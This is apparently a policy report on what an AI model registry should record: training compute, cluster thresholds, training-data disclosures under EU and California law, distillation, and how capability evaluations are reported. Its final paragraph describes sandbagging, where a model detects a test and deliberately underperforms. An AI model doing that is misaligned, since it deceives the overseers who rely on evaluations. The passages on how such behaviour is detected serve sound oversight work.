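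Better data seems to account for much of the gain in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each combination of public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data gave the same improvement as 12 times as much compute, and better model design the same as 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent. If they multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, which means the compute needed for a given score halved every 13 months. That is slower than the three estimates above.

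The experiment used less than a millionth of the hypothetical model's compute, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure. Still, two models with identical compute entries could differ a good deal in ability because one developer filtered its data better.

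The newest evidence comes from developers' records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 of the models for METR, which evaluates frontier AI. All the models were tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

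One possible explanation is that OpenAI found much better methods, in which case its compute figures would have become a poor guide to its models. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the spare computing capacity that had built up. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

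A compute registry would help settle this dispute, because the loss curve alone can't show whether an improvement came from more compute or better methods. If OpenAI's pretraining compute rose sharply in early 2026, gw is at least partly right and compute remains informative. If it barely changed while loss fell, most of the improvement came from methods.

Loss could be a useful extra field, but it should not replace compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss scores vary with the training data and how text is split into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Loss also does not reflect anything done after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o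 and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A compute total that includes reinforcement learning would reflect some of that difference. Reinforcement learning is also no longer a small share of the total. A forum comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that xAI used almost as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. If the developer of the hypothetical model did the same, the model's total would be about 2.4×10^26. But nobody has shown that an operation used for reinforcement learning adds the same ability as one used for pretraining, which is another reason to record the two amounts separately.

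Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, further weakens the link between compute and ability. Training a model with 5×10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens written by the hypothetical model takes only 3×10^24 operations. The Commission leaves out the 1.2×10^26 operations that trained the hypothetical model, but it counts the 10^25 that went into writing the text if the text is private. The total of 1.3×10^25 puts the small model over the European threshold. A developer that bought the text from a competitor wouldn't know the size of the competitor's model, so it could only guess how many operations went into writing the text.

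Capability also depends on the compute a customer uses to run the model, which a training total does not include. The hypothetical model uses about 10^12 operations to write a token, so an agent that writes ten million tokens on a hard problem uses about 10^19. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration in AI progress to the months when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning at the time, so the two contributions are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It came from a test that limits how much extra running time can help, because it allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.

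Officials can reasonably use training compute to decide which planned models deserve attention, but it is a poor way to rank finished models by how dangerous they are. A model trained with 9×10^25 operations may be more dangerous than one trained with 2×10^26, and officials will learn this only by testing them.

### When a group of chips becomes a reportable cluster

The Commerce draft also required a company to report a computing cluster if its machines were connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second and the cluster's theoretical maximum for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second. The machines only had to be connected "transitively", so two machines linked through a third belonged to the same cluster. The draft excluded sparsity from the theoretical maximum. Sparsity is a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and it lets chip makers advertise roughly double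 the ordinary speed.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. It could therefore complete three runs of reportable size between two of the draft's quarterly notifications. A register of clusters would have given officials some warning even when a company changed its training plans between filings.

The company would probably not have had to report the hypothetical model's own cluster, however. The cluster's 50,000 chips have a combined peak of 5×10^19 operations per second, half the threshold. The company would still have had to report the training run, which used well over 10^26 operations in 70 days. The draft doesn't specify which chip speed its "theoretical maximum" refers to. If it meant the faster 8-bit speed, the same cluster would reach exactly 10^20, and one more chip would make it reportable.

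### Several sites, rented chips and foreign data centres

A developer can train one model across several data centres. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes different text, and the sites then exchange the adjustments they have calculated. For the hypothetical model, one full set of adjustments takes up about 10^12 bytes if all its parameters are active and each adjustment takes two bytes. Sending that set over a 300-gigabit-per-second link would take about 27 seconds. This is far too slow if the sites must exchange adjustments every few seconds, but workable with methods that exchange them only once every few hundred steps.

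Two sites could therefore train one model without counting as a single cluster under the Commerce draft. If each had 60,000 chips and a 200-gigabit link joined them, each site would have a peak of 6×10^19 operations per second and neither would be reportable, though together they would exceed the threshold. The draft's separate rule on training runs closes much of this gap because it applies wherever the operations take place. A registry entry for such a run should still list each site's share of the compute. Otherwise, officials might compare the total with the chips at one site and wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated.

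Renting creates different problems. The Commerce draft applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and it is unclear whether a developer possesses the machines it rents. The cloud company would presumably report the cluster and the developer would report the training run, but the draft did not require either filing to identify the other, so officials would have to guess which filings matched. They might also count the same chips twice if both companies reported the capacity, or attribute a cloud company's entire cluster to a developer that had rented a quarter of it.

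The draft rule covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, so an American developer could not have avoided it by building abroad in its own name. A developer could have argued, however, that the rule did not apply to a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, which is not organised under American law. The rule also did not cover foreign companies that rented American chips. The American owner would have reported the cluster, but the foreign tenant would have had no duty to report what it was training.

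### The dispute over exact locations

The Commerce draft's list of questions omitted the cluster locations that Executive Order 14110 called for, but the list was open-ended, so the department could still have asked for them. McKernon and colleagues cite a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that would also collect locations, along with the number and types of chips, but they recommend against it.

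They argue that a list of sites could help someone plan an attack, sabotage or espionage, and that details of the hardware could make it easier to steal a model. They doubt that governments would keep the list safe, citing the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They also expect developers to resist, and see no clear, immediate use for the information.

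McKernon and colleagues propose that a developer report the total capacity of its clusters in operations per second, and whether it deploys its model on its own machines or through a cloud provider, which it would have to name. They suggest, less firmly, that it also report the number and types of chips and any large increase in capacity.

Officials can easily check the compute figure against the developer's computing capacity. A developer with 10^20 operations per second needs about 11.6 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, even at 100% utilisation. The cloud question covers only deployment and should be reworded to include training, because a developer may train with one provider and serve customers through another.

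Regulators have a stronger case for knowing the country where a model is trained than for knowing a more precise location. The country determines which courts can issue orders about the machines and which export controls apply to the chips, and officials need to know this before anything goes wrong. They need a street address for less common tasks, such as counting the chips or sending police to a break-in. A registry whose staff have no power to enter a data centre has little routine use for the address.

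Recording a data centre's address is less dangerous than McKernon and colleagues suggest. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, roughly enough for a million American homes. A company can't build such a site without grid connections and building permits, or without neighbours noticing, so a foreign intelligence service will already know where it is. Outsiders usually can't see which model is training in which building, on what dates, or where the finished weights are. A file that combined those facts would be much more useful to a thief than a list of addresses.

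For each training site, the registry could record the country, the operator, the capacity and the share of the training run done there. The developer would keep the addresses and supply them within a day of a request. Officials would then depend on the company's cooperation in an emergency, and would have to ask for an address before they could use electricity records to look for undeclared chips there. A government that intends to inspect data centres should collect the addresses from the start and store them separately from the model entries.

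## Training data and its sources

Training compute does not reflect the quality of a model's data, so a registry might also ask about the data at one of four levels of detail.

| Level | Entry for the hypothetical model | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and type | 4×10^13 tokens, mostly text | Check the compute figure and pick out models trained on unusual data, such as DNA |
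| Categories of source | Web pages, licensed archives, users' chats, other models' output | Decide what to ask next, and whether the privacy regulator should ask it |
| Named datasets and websites | Each main dataset with its version, and the most-scraped domains | Find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be illegal or sabotaged |
| The data itself | About 160 terabytes of text | Search for a particular book, virus genome or test question |

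In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. No government had a list of the affected models, and registry entries that named training datasets would have helped identify them.

None of the seven schemes requires developers to hand over their training data. A registry could store it, since 160 terabytes fits on eight large hard drives, but a thief who copied the files would get the results of years of a company's filtering work. Officials could get most of the benefit of holding the data by having the developer keep it and search it for them, though they would have to trust the developer to search all of it.

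### The EU's confidential file and public summary

The EU requires developers to write two documents about training data, one public and one confidential. The AI Act's annexes list the contents of the confidential one. Companies that build products on a model may see the type of data, where it came from, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. The AI Office may also see the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

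Developers can record all this on the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, explains that officials receive their items only on request. Officials must state a legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for what they strictly need. The AI Office therefore has no standing record of any developer's training data.

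The second document is the public summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different requirements for each kind of source.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
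| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own web scraping | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, its type, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used |
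| Anything else | A description |

The developer reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. These ranges are too broad to be useful for checking compute. The hypothetical model's 40 trillion tokens belong in the top box, along with those of much smaller models. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these summaries, found GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 in the same box as an open model with three billion parameters.

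A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. If half of the hypothetical model's text came from public datasets, one with almost 600 billion tokens could go unnamed. That is more than all of GPT-3's training data, which McKernon and colleagues put at 499 billion tokens.

The rule on domains has a bigger gap because it covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from it could name that one dataset and list no websites.

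### Two summaries from frontier developers

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but not which of its many versions OpenAI used. For the most-scraped domains, it lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no addresses. It dates OpenAI's own crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Either some of this material came from someone else's crawl or the dates refer to something else, perhaps when the pages were created.

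The answers about user data are also easy to misread. OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained the model on interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" when asked whether it used data from its other products, and gives ChatGPT and Codex as examples. The "no" is presumably true because nobody outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra yet.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is no more informative about domains. The template requires names in the form "example.com", but Anthropic lists ".com, .org, and .net". The summary does disclose that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books, and that Anthropic may also train on its employees' use of internal-only models.

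A developer willing to disclose its data can give a fuller answer. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open Apertus 1.5 models, reports a total of 17 trillion tokens and names more than a dozen datasets, most with their licences. The institute ticks "yes" for synthetic data but does not name the models that produced it.

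Omissions are common in public summaries of training data. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since counted 80 published summaries and 46 missing ones. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gives both a D+ for usefulness.

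Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the lab scores up to 242 items, weights them by its own view of their importance, and counts optional fields as mandatory. Its grades are therefore not verdicts on legality. A model trained only on licensed data can also score well while revealing little, because the template requires few details about such data. The image developer Bria got full marks for transparency on all its data sources this way.

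The missing domain lists look like a real breach, though. Developers might reply that the Commission's own notice describes the list as a summary "in a summarized narrative form", although that wording doesn't fit a list well. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the lab, it is now investigating compliance.

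### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026, and is separate from SB 53 and much broader. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that it covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians, whatever the model's size. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners and the number and types of data points. They must also state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the datasets were bought or licensed. The EU template also covers licences, but it has no yes-or-no question about copyrighted material.

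California's AB 2013 is weaker than the EU's law. It doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details about particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the style of Anthropic's filing that Claude wrote it, but this wouldn't matter much if the contents were specific.

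AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law* reports that xAI sued the state to stop the law and that a federal judge refused to block enforcement.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

McKernon and colleagues would have a registry collect much less than either law. Developers would report the number of training tokens, accurate to within 5%, and select the types of data from a list. They would not have to disclose where the data came from or whether it was under copyright, at least at first. (The report's executive summary lists "provenance" among the required items, which contradicts the detailed recommendation.)

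Their reasons are practical. Data is an important competitive advantage, and a detailed account of its sources can expose a developer to lawsuits and public criticism. They expect developers to oppose such a requirement strongly enough to delay or block the whole registry.

Rights holders want disclosure because it exposes developers to lawsuits. They can't enforce a copyright without knowing who used the work, and the AI Act lists helping them do so as a purpose of the public summary. In March 2025, major copyright holders complained that the draft Code of Practice would give them no real help in enforcing their rights (Fortune, 2025). The final template doesn't help them much either, because even a complete list of domains wouldn't show whether a developer had used a particular article or song.

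Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a digital policy group, disputes the claim about trade secrets. It argues that all the major developers pretrain on essentially the same data, all the public text they can get, so honest summaries would be nearly identical and reveal no secrets. This is plausible but hard to confirm while no developer publishes a list of its training data. The argument also applies only to pretraining, and the tasks that a company pays experts to write for post-training probably do differ from its competitors'.

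The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the valuable secrets are mostly in how a developer filters its data and in what proportions it mixes the sources, and the EU template covers neither. Disclosing dataset names would do a developer little commercial harm, though it might expose the developer to substantial legal liability.

McKernon and colleagues are right to leave copyright status out of a registry concerned with safety, because few of its officials' decisions would depend on it. But they go too far in leaving out all information about sources. Developers could quickly report the categories of source and the names and versions of the main datasets, and officials would need this information if somebody found illegal or sabotaged material in a widely used dataset. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) warn that policies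 modelled on food labels often miss their aims because they take little account of research on what makes disclosure effective. That is a reason to choose a few items with a clear use rather than copy the whole EU template.

### Biological data and the 10^23 threshold

Biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins, matters more for safety than its volume suggests. A model trained on it can predict the effect of a mutation or propose new sequences, which helps in designing medicines but might also help somebody make a virus more dangerous.

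Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. The Commerce draft kept only the general threshold, and no scheme now in force has a separate one for biological data.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The six-operations formula gives about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because of the risk of misuse, a choice that officials could not learn about from a compute figure.

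However, the word "primarily" left a gap. If a model were trained with 5×10^25 operations and a tenth of its tokens were biological sequences, it would have had more than twice as much biological training as Evo 2, but neither threshold would have covered it.

McKernon and colleagues include "genetic, biological, or bioinformatics data" on their list of data types, along with data on the toxicity of chemicals. Recording only that a model was trained on biological data wouldn't distinguish it much from other models, since any training set with scientific papers contains some sequences. It would be more useful to record the number of biological tokens and the broad categories of dangerous material the developer removed. The entry should not list the removed files in detail, because someone looking for dangerous material could use the list to find it.

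The EU's public summary is a poor source of information about biological sequences in training data. A collection of 10^11 DNA letters stored as text would be 0.25% of the hypothetical model's data and would probably fall below the 3% threshold. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's mentions biological sequences.

### Models trained on other models

An entry might also name any other model whose output the developer used for training. Such distillation weakens the link between compute and ability, and it can pass the older model's faults on to the new one. In their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights.

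OpenAI's summary names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If somebody found a hidden flaw in GPT-5.5, officials would know to check GPT-6 Astra for it. A flaw in one of the "third-party models" that OpenAI also used would be harder to trace, because OpenAI doesn't name them.

Distillation can also cause disputes between companies. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using that output to build competing models.

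A registry would need to record how many training tokens came from each model's output and how the developer obtained them, because a few thousand answers matter much less than a trillion tokens. A company that had broken a competitor's terms would have good reason to leave the field blank, but a specific answer is easier to disprove than a general assurance. DeepSeek states in its V4 model card that it acquires and uses all its data legally, a claim that an investigator could hardly test. If DeepSeek stated that it had used no output from OpenAI's models, officials could compare that answer with OpenAI's records of suspicious accounts.

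The field should cover only deliberate use, because no developer can trace all the chatbot-written text now on the web. It should include ready-made collections of another model's answers. Under the EU template, a developer that downloads such a collection reports it as a public dataset, but needn't name the model that wrote it, or the collection itself if it is below the 3% line.

A registry also has to cover foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model there, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have now published summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's list has none from their Chinese competitors Moonshot or Alibaba.

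## Results of capability evaluations

Capability evaluations directly test what a model can do, while training compute and training data are only indirect evidence of it. A registry could record the results, but a score depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so an entry reading only "virology test: 59%" would be of little use to officials.

### How a virology score changed with the test format

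The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI ran an early version on its model o3 and published the result in April 2025. That version used multiple-choice questions with one right answer each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer to a question. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

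Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to show how much the format can affect scores. The first pair of scores suggests that o3 was no better than its predecessor at a dangerous kind of laboratory work, while the second pair shows a clear improvement. Reed et al. think the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so a better model could no longer score higher. The early version also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

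The comparison with people also depends on the format. According to the paper that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged about 22%, but they took the harder version. An official who compared that figure with o3's 59% on the easier version would put the model 37 points ahead of the experts, but its lead on the harder version was 22 points.

### Seven facts to file with each score

An entry should describe the test, including its format and number of questions, and give seven facts about how the tester ran it and how to read the result.

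| Fact | Possible entry for the hypothetical model | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The version released to customers, tested two weeks earlier | Applying an old score to a model that has since had more training |
| Safeguards | Off | Reading a refusal to answer as an inability to answer |
| Tools and compute | Web search, a code editor and up to two million tokens per task | Underrating a model that customers will run with better tools |
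| Number of attempts | Ten per task; one success counts | Comparing the best of ten tries with a single try |
| Human baseline | Thirty specialists, same questions and format | Having no idea whether 44% is high |
| Who ran the test | The developer's staff; an outside group repeated part of it | Treating a company's own result as independent |
| Result that would cause concern | Any score above the specialists' average, a level set before testing | Accepting whatever explanation the developer offers afterwards |

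Some of these facts can change a score greatly. Suppose the hypothetical model can answer 60% of the questions correctly, but its safeguards make it refuse two thirds of those. It will score 20%, and anyone who bypasses the safeguards will have a model that scores 60%.

The number of attempts matters most on hard tasks. If a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is about 65%. That figure matters to a hacker who needs only one working attack, while a customer who wants reliable work cares about the 10%. A registry used to track misuse risk should therefore record both success rates.

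Small tests also produce noisy scores. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. For a score of 60% on a test that size, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33), or about 17 percentage points either way. The nine-point gap between o3 and o1 would equal about three questions on such a test.

Developers have the most discretion in deciding which result would cause concern. If a company decides what counts as dangerous only after it has seen the score, it can always find a reason why the score is acceptable. A registry could prevent this by having the developer file the score that would cause concern before testing begins.

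### What each scheme demands

The Commerce Department's draft rule in the Federal Register would have required companies to report their red-teaming results and how they had addressed the problems they found. A test of virology knowledge doesn't clearly count as red-teaming, although the draft's catch-all question about safety and reliability would probably have covered it. The draft counted a model as potentially dangerous even if safeguards stopped users from reaching its unsafe capabilities, but did not require companies to test models with the safeguards off.

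The EU Code of Practice goes into far more detail. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Model Report to include all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Signatories must also explain how they ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where those apply. They must describe the time, access and other resources their testers had, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability.

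Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like but will often miss its faults. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time, and the office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets the office ask for more samples, and the office should do so routinely for any test on which a company's safety argument depends.

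The state laws require much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Section 1421, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the same summaries.

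Neither law requires a score, so a developer could arguably comply by writing that it had tested the model's knowledge of biology, found the risk acceptable and involved one outside group. Both laws let developers report this in a system card, the long document about a model's testing that most large developers already publish, so the public will often get more than the laws require.

McKernon and colleagues give seven examples of what a registry could request:

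- the types of evaluation (capability, safety, security or alignment, which means how well a model's goals match its users')
- a brief description of each method
- the main scores, with breakdowns
- results for each individual question, where possible
- red-teaming results, including successful attempts to get round safeguards
- the risks that testing found, with plans to reduce them
- any mismatch between the model's behaviour and its intended goals

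The question-by-question results would be the most valuable of these, because officials could use them to recalculate the score and see which answers were refusals. But the list leaves out most of the conditions officials would need to know to interpret a score.

| Fact | Commerce draft | EU Code | California and New York | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | No | Yes | No | Part |
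| Safeguards on or off | Part | Yes | No | Part |
| Tools and compute | No | Yes | No | Part |
| Number of attempts | No | Part | No | Part |
| Human baseline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Who ran the test | No | Yes | Part | No |
| Result that would cause concern | No | Yes | Part | No |

"Part" means a broader item might cover the fact. For example, a "brief description" of a method could mention tools and attempts, but a developer could leave them out. California and New York require developers to describe their danger thresholds in a separate framework, so a reader would have to match the two documents.

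Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California State Assembly's analysis lists that exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The exception would probably cover an honest underestimate from a weak test.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, criticises the law for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standards for what those commitments should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more favourable, describing SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. On evaluation results, ARI's criticism is stronger, because the law's section on transparency reports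 gives the state no right to see the underlying data or repeat a test. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### Set tests or the developer's own

McKernon and colleagues recommend that, for now, a registry ask developers for the results of whatever tests they chose to run, rather than require them all to run the same ones. They argue that existing tests can detect known threats but can't show that a model is safe overall, and that passing an official test might give the public false confidence. They would add required tests gradually as the science improves.

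The main argument for prescribing which tests developers run is that officials could compare the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported some version of the virology test in spring 2025, but they used different question sets and formats and gave different supporting details, so nobody could reliably rank the three models from the published scores. A developer that chooses its own tests can also choose ones that make its model look harmless.

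A test written into a regulation would soon be too easy, and the regulation would take time to change. The test's questions might also leak into training data, after which a high score could show only that the model had memorised the answers. Developers would have a reason to prepare their models for the official test and neglect dangers it didn't cover.

The EU sets a quality standard for evaluations rather than naming specific tests. Evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", and another team must be able to reproduce them. This gives developers room to improve their methods, but it leaves the AI Office to argue with each company about what counts as state of the art. Common technical guidance would help settle those arguments. ExecutiveGov reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on how to design and run automated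 benchmarks.

A registry could specify the subjects and the reporting format but let developers choose the tests. For each of three subjects (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and escape from human control), a developer would file at least one result with the seven facts, or state that it had not tested. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that national security experts who receive a worrying report could propose further evaluations. Officials would also have grounds to request an evaluation if a developer stated that it had not tested for one of these subjects.

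Governments can also run some comparable tests themselves. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside other models. It published error bars and an appendix on its methods, and judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. To test a closed model, officials would need access from the company, which a registry alone doesn't require it to give.

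### How well developers disclose results now

Most large developers publish evaluation results voluntarily, but usually without enough detail for others to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from data workers' instructions to economic impact. The researchers asked each company for a report and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't submit one. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

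Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the standard for several indicators. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but reveal little about their methods. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't tell how much of a score might be due to memorisation.

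*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the human baseline and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The standard rates only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test with thorough documentation could score well.

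Reed and colleagues applied a set of reporting criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately, then all three analysts discussed disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partly.

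| Model report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, on long-form biology questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind's report gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, they found that it had beaten experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

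Seven of the criteria were not met by any report for any test. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

All three analysts helped write the standard they were applying, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The sample also favours the industry, because the analysts chose some of the most detailed reports of their time. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for 2026 system cards or for the first year of reports under SB 53, so it is unclear whether the law has improved reporting.

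### How results mislead or go out of date

A high score is better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with more time, better tools or different instructions. A high score can still mislead if the model memorised the answers or guessed luckily. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and concludes that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

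Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The EU Code requires signatories' elicitation to match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools that ordinary customers are likely to give it. It suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. A registry could record how long the testers had and how much they spent, so that officials don't give a three-day search that found no dangerous abilities the same weight as a two-month one.

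A test is saturated when models get nearly every question right, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated all of Anthropic's existing hacking tests. A registry that recorded only those scores would show no further change, even if later models improved greatly. Entries should therefore flag saturated tests, and the developer should add a harder test or explain what other evidence it is using.

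Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes sandbagging, in which a model detects an evaluation and deliberately does worse. Testers can check for sandbagging by briefly training the model on the task. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably had the ability already and either withheld it or needed better instructions. The method is imperfect because longer training could teach the model something new.

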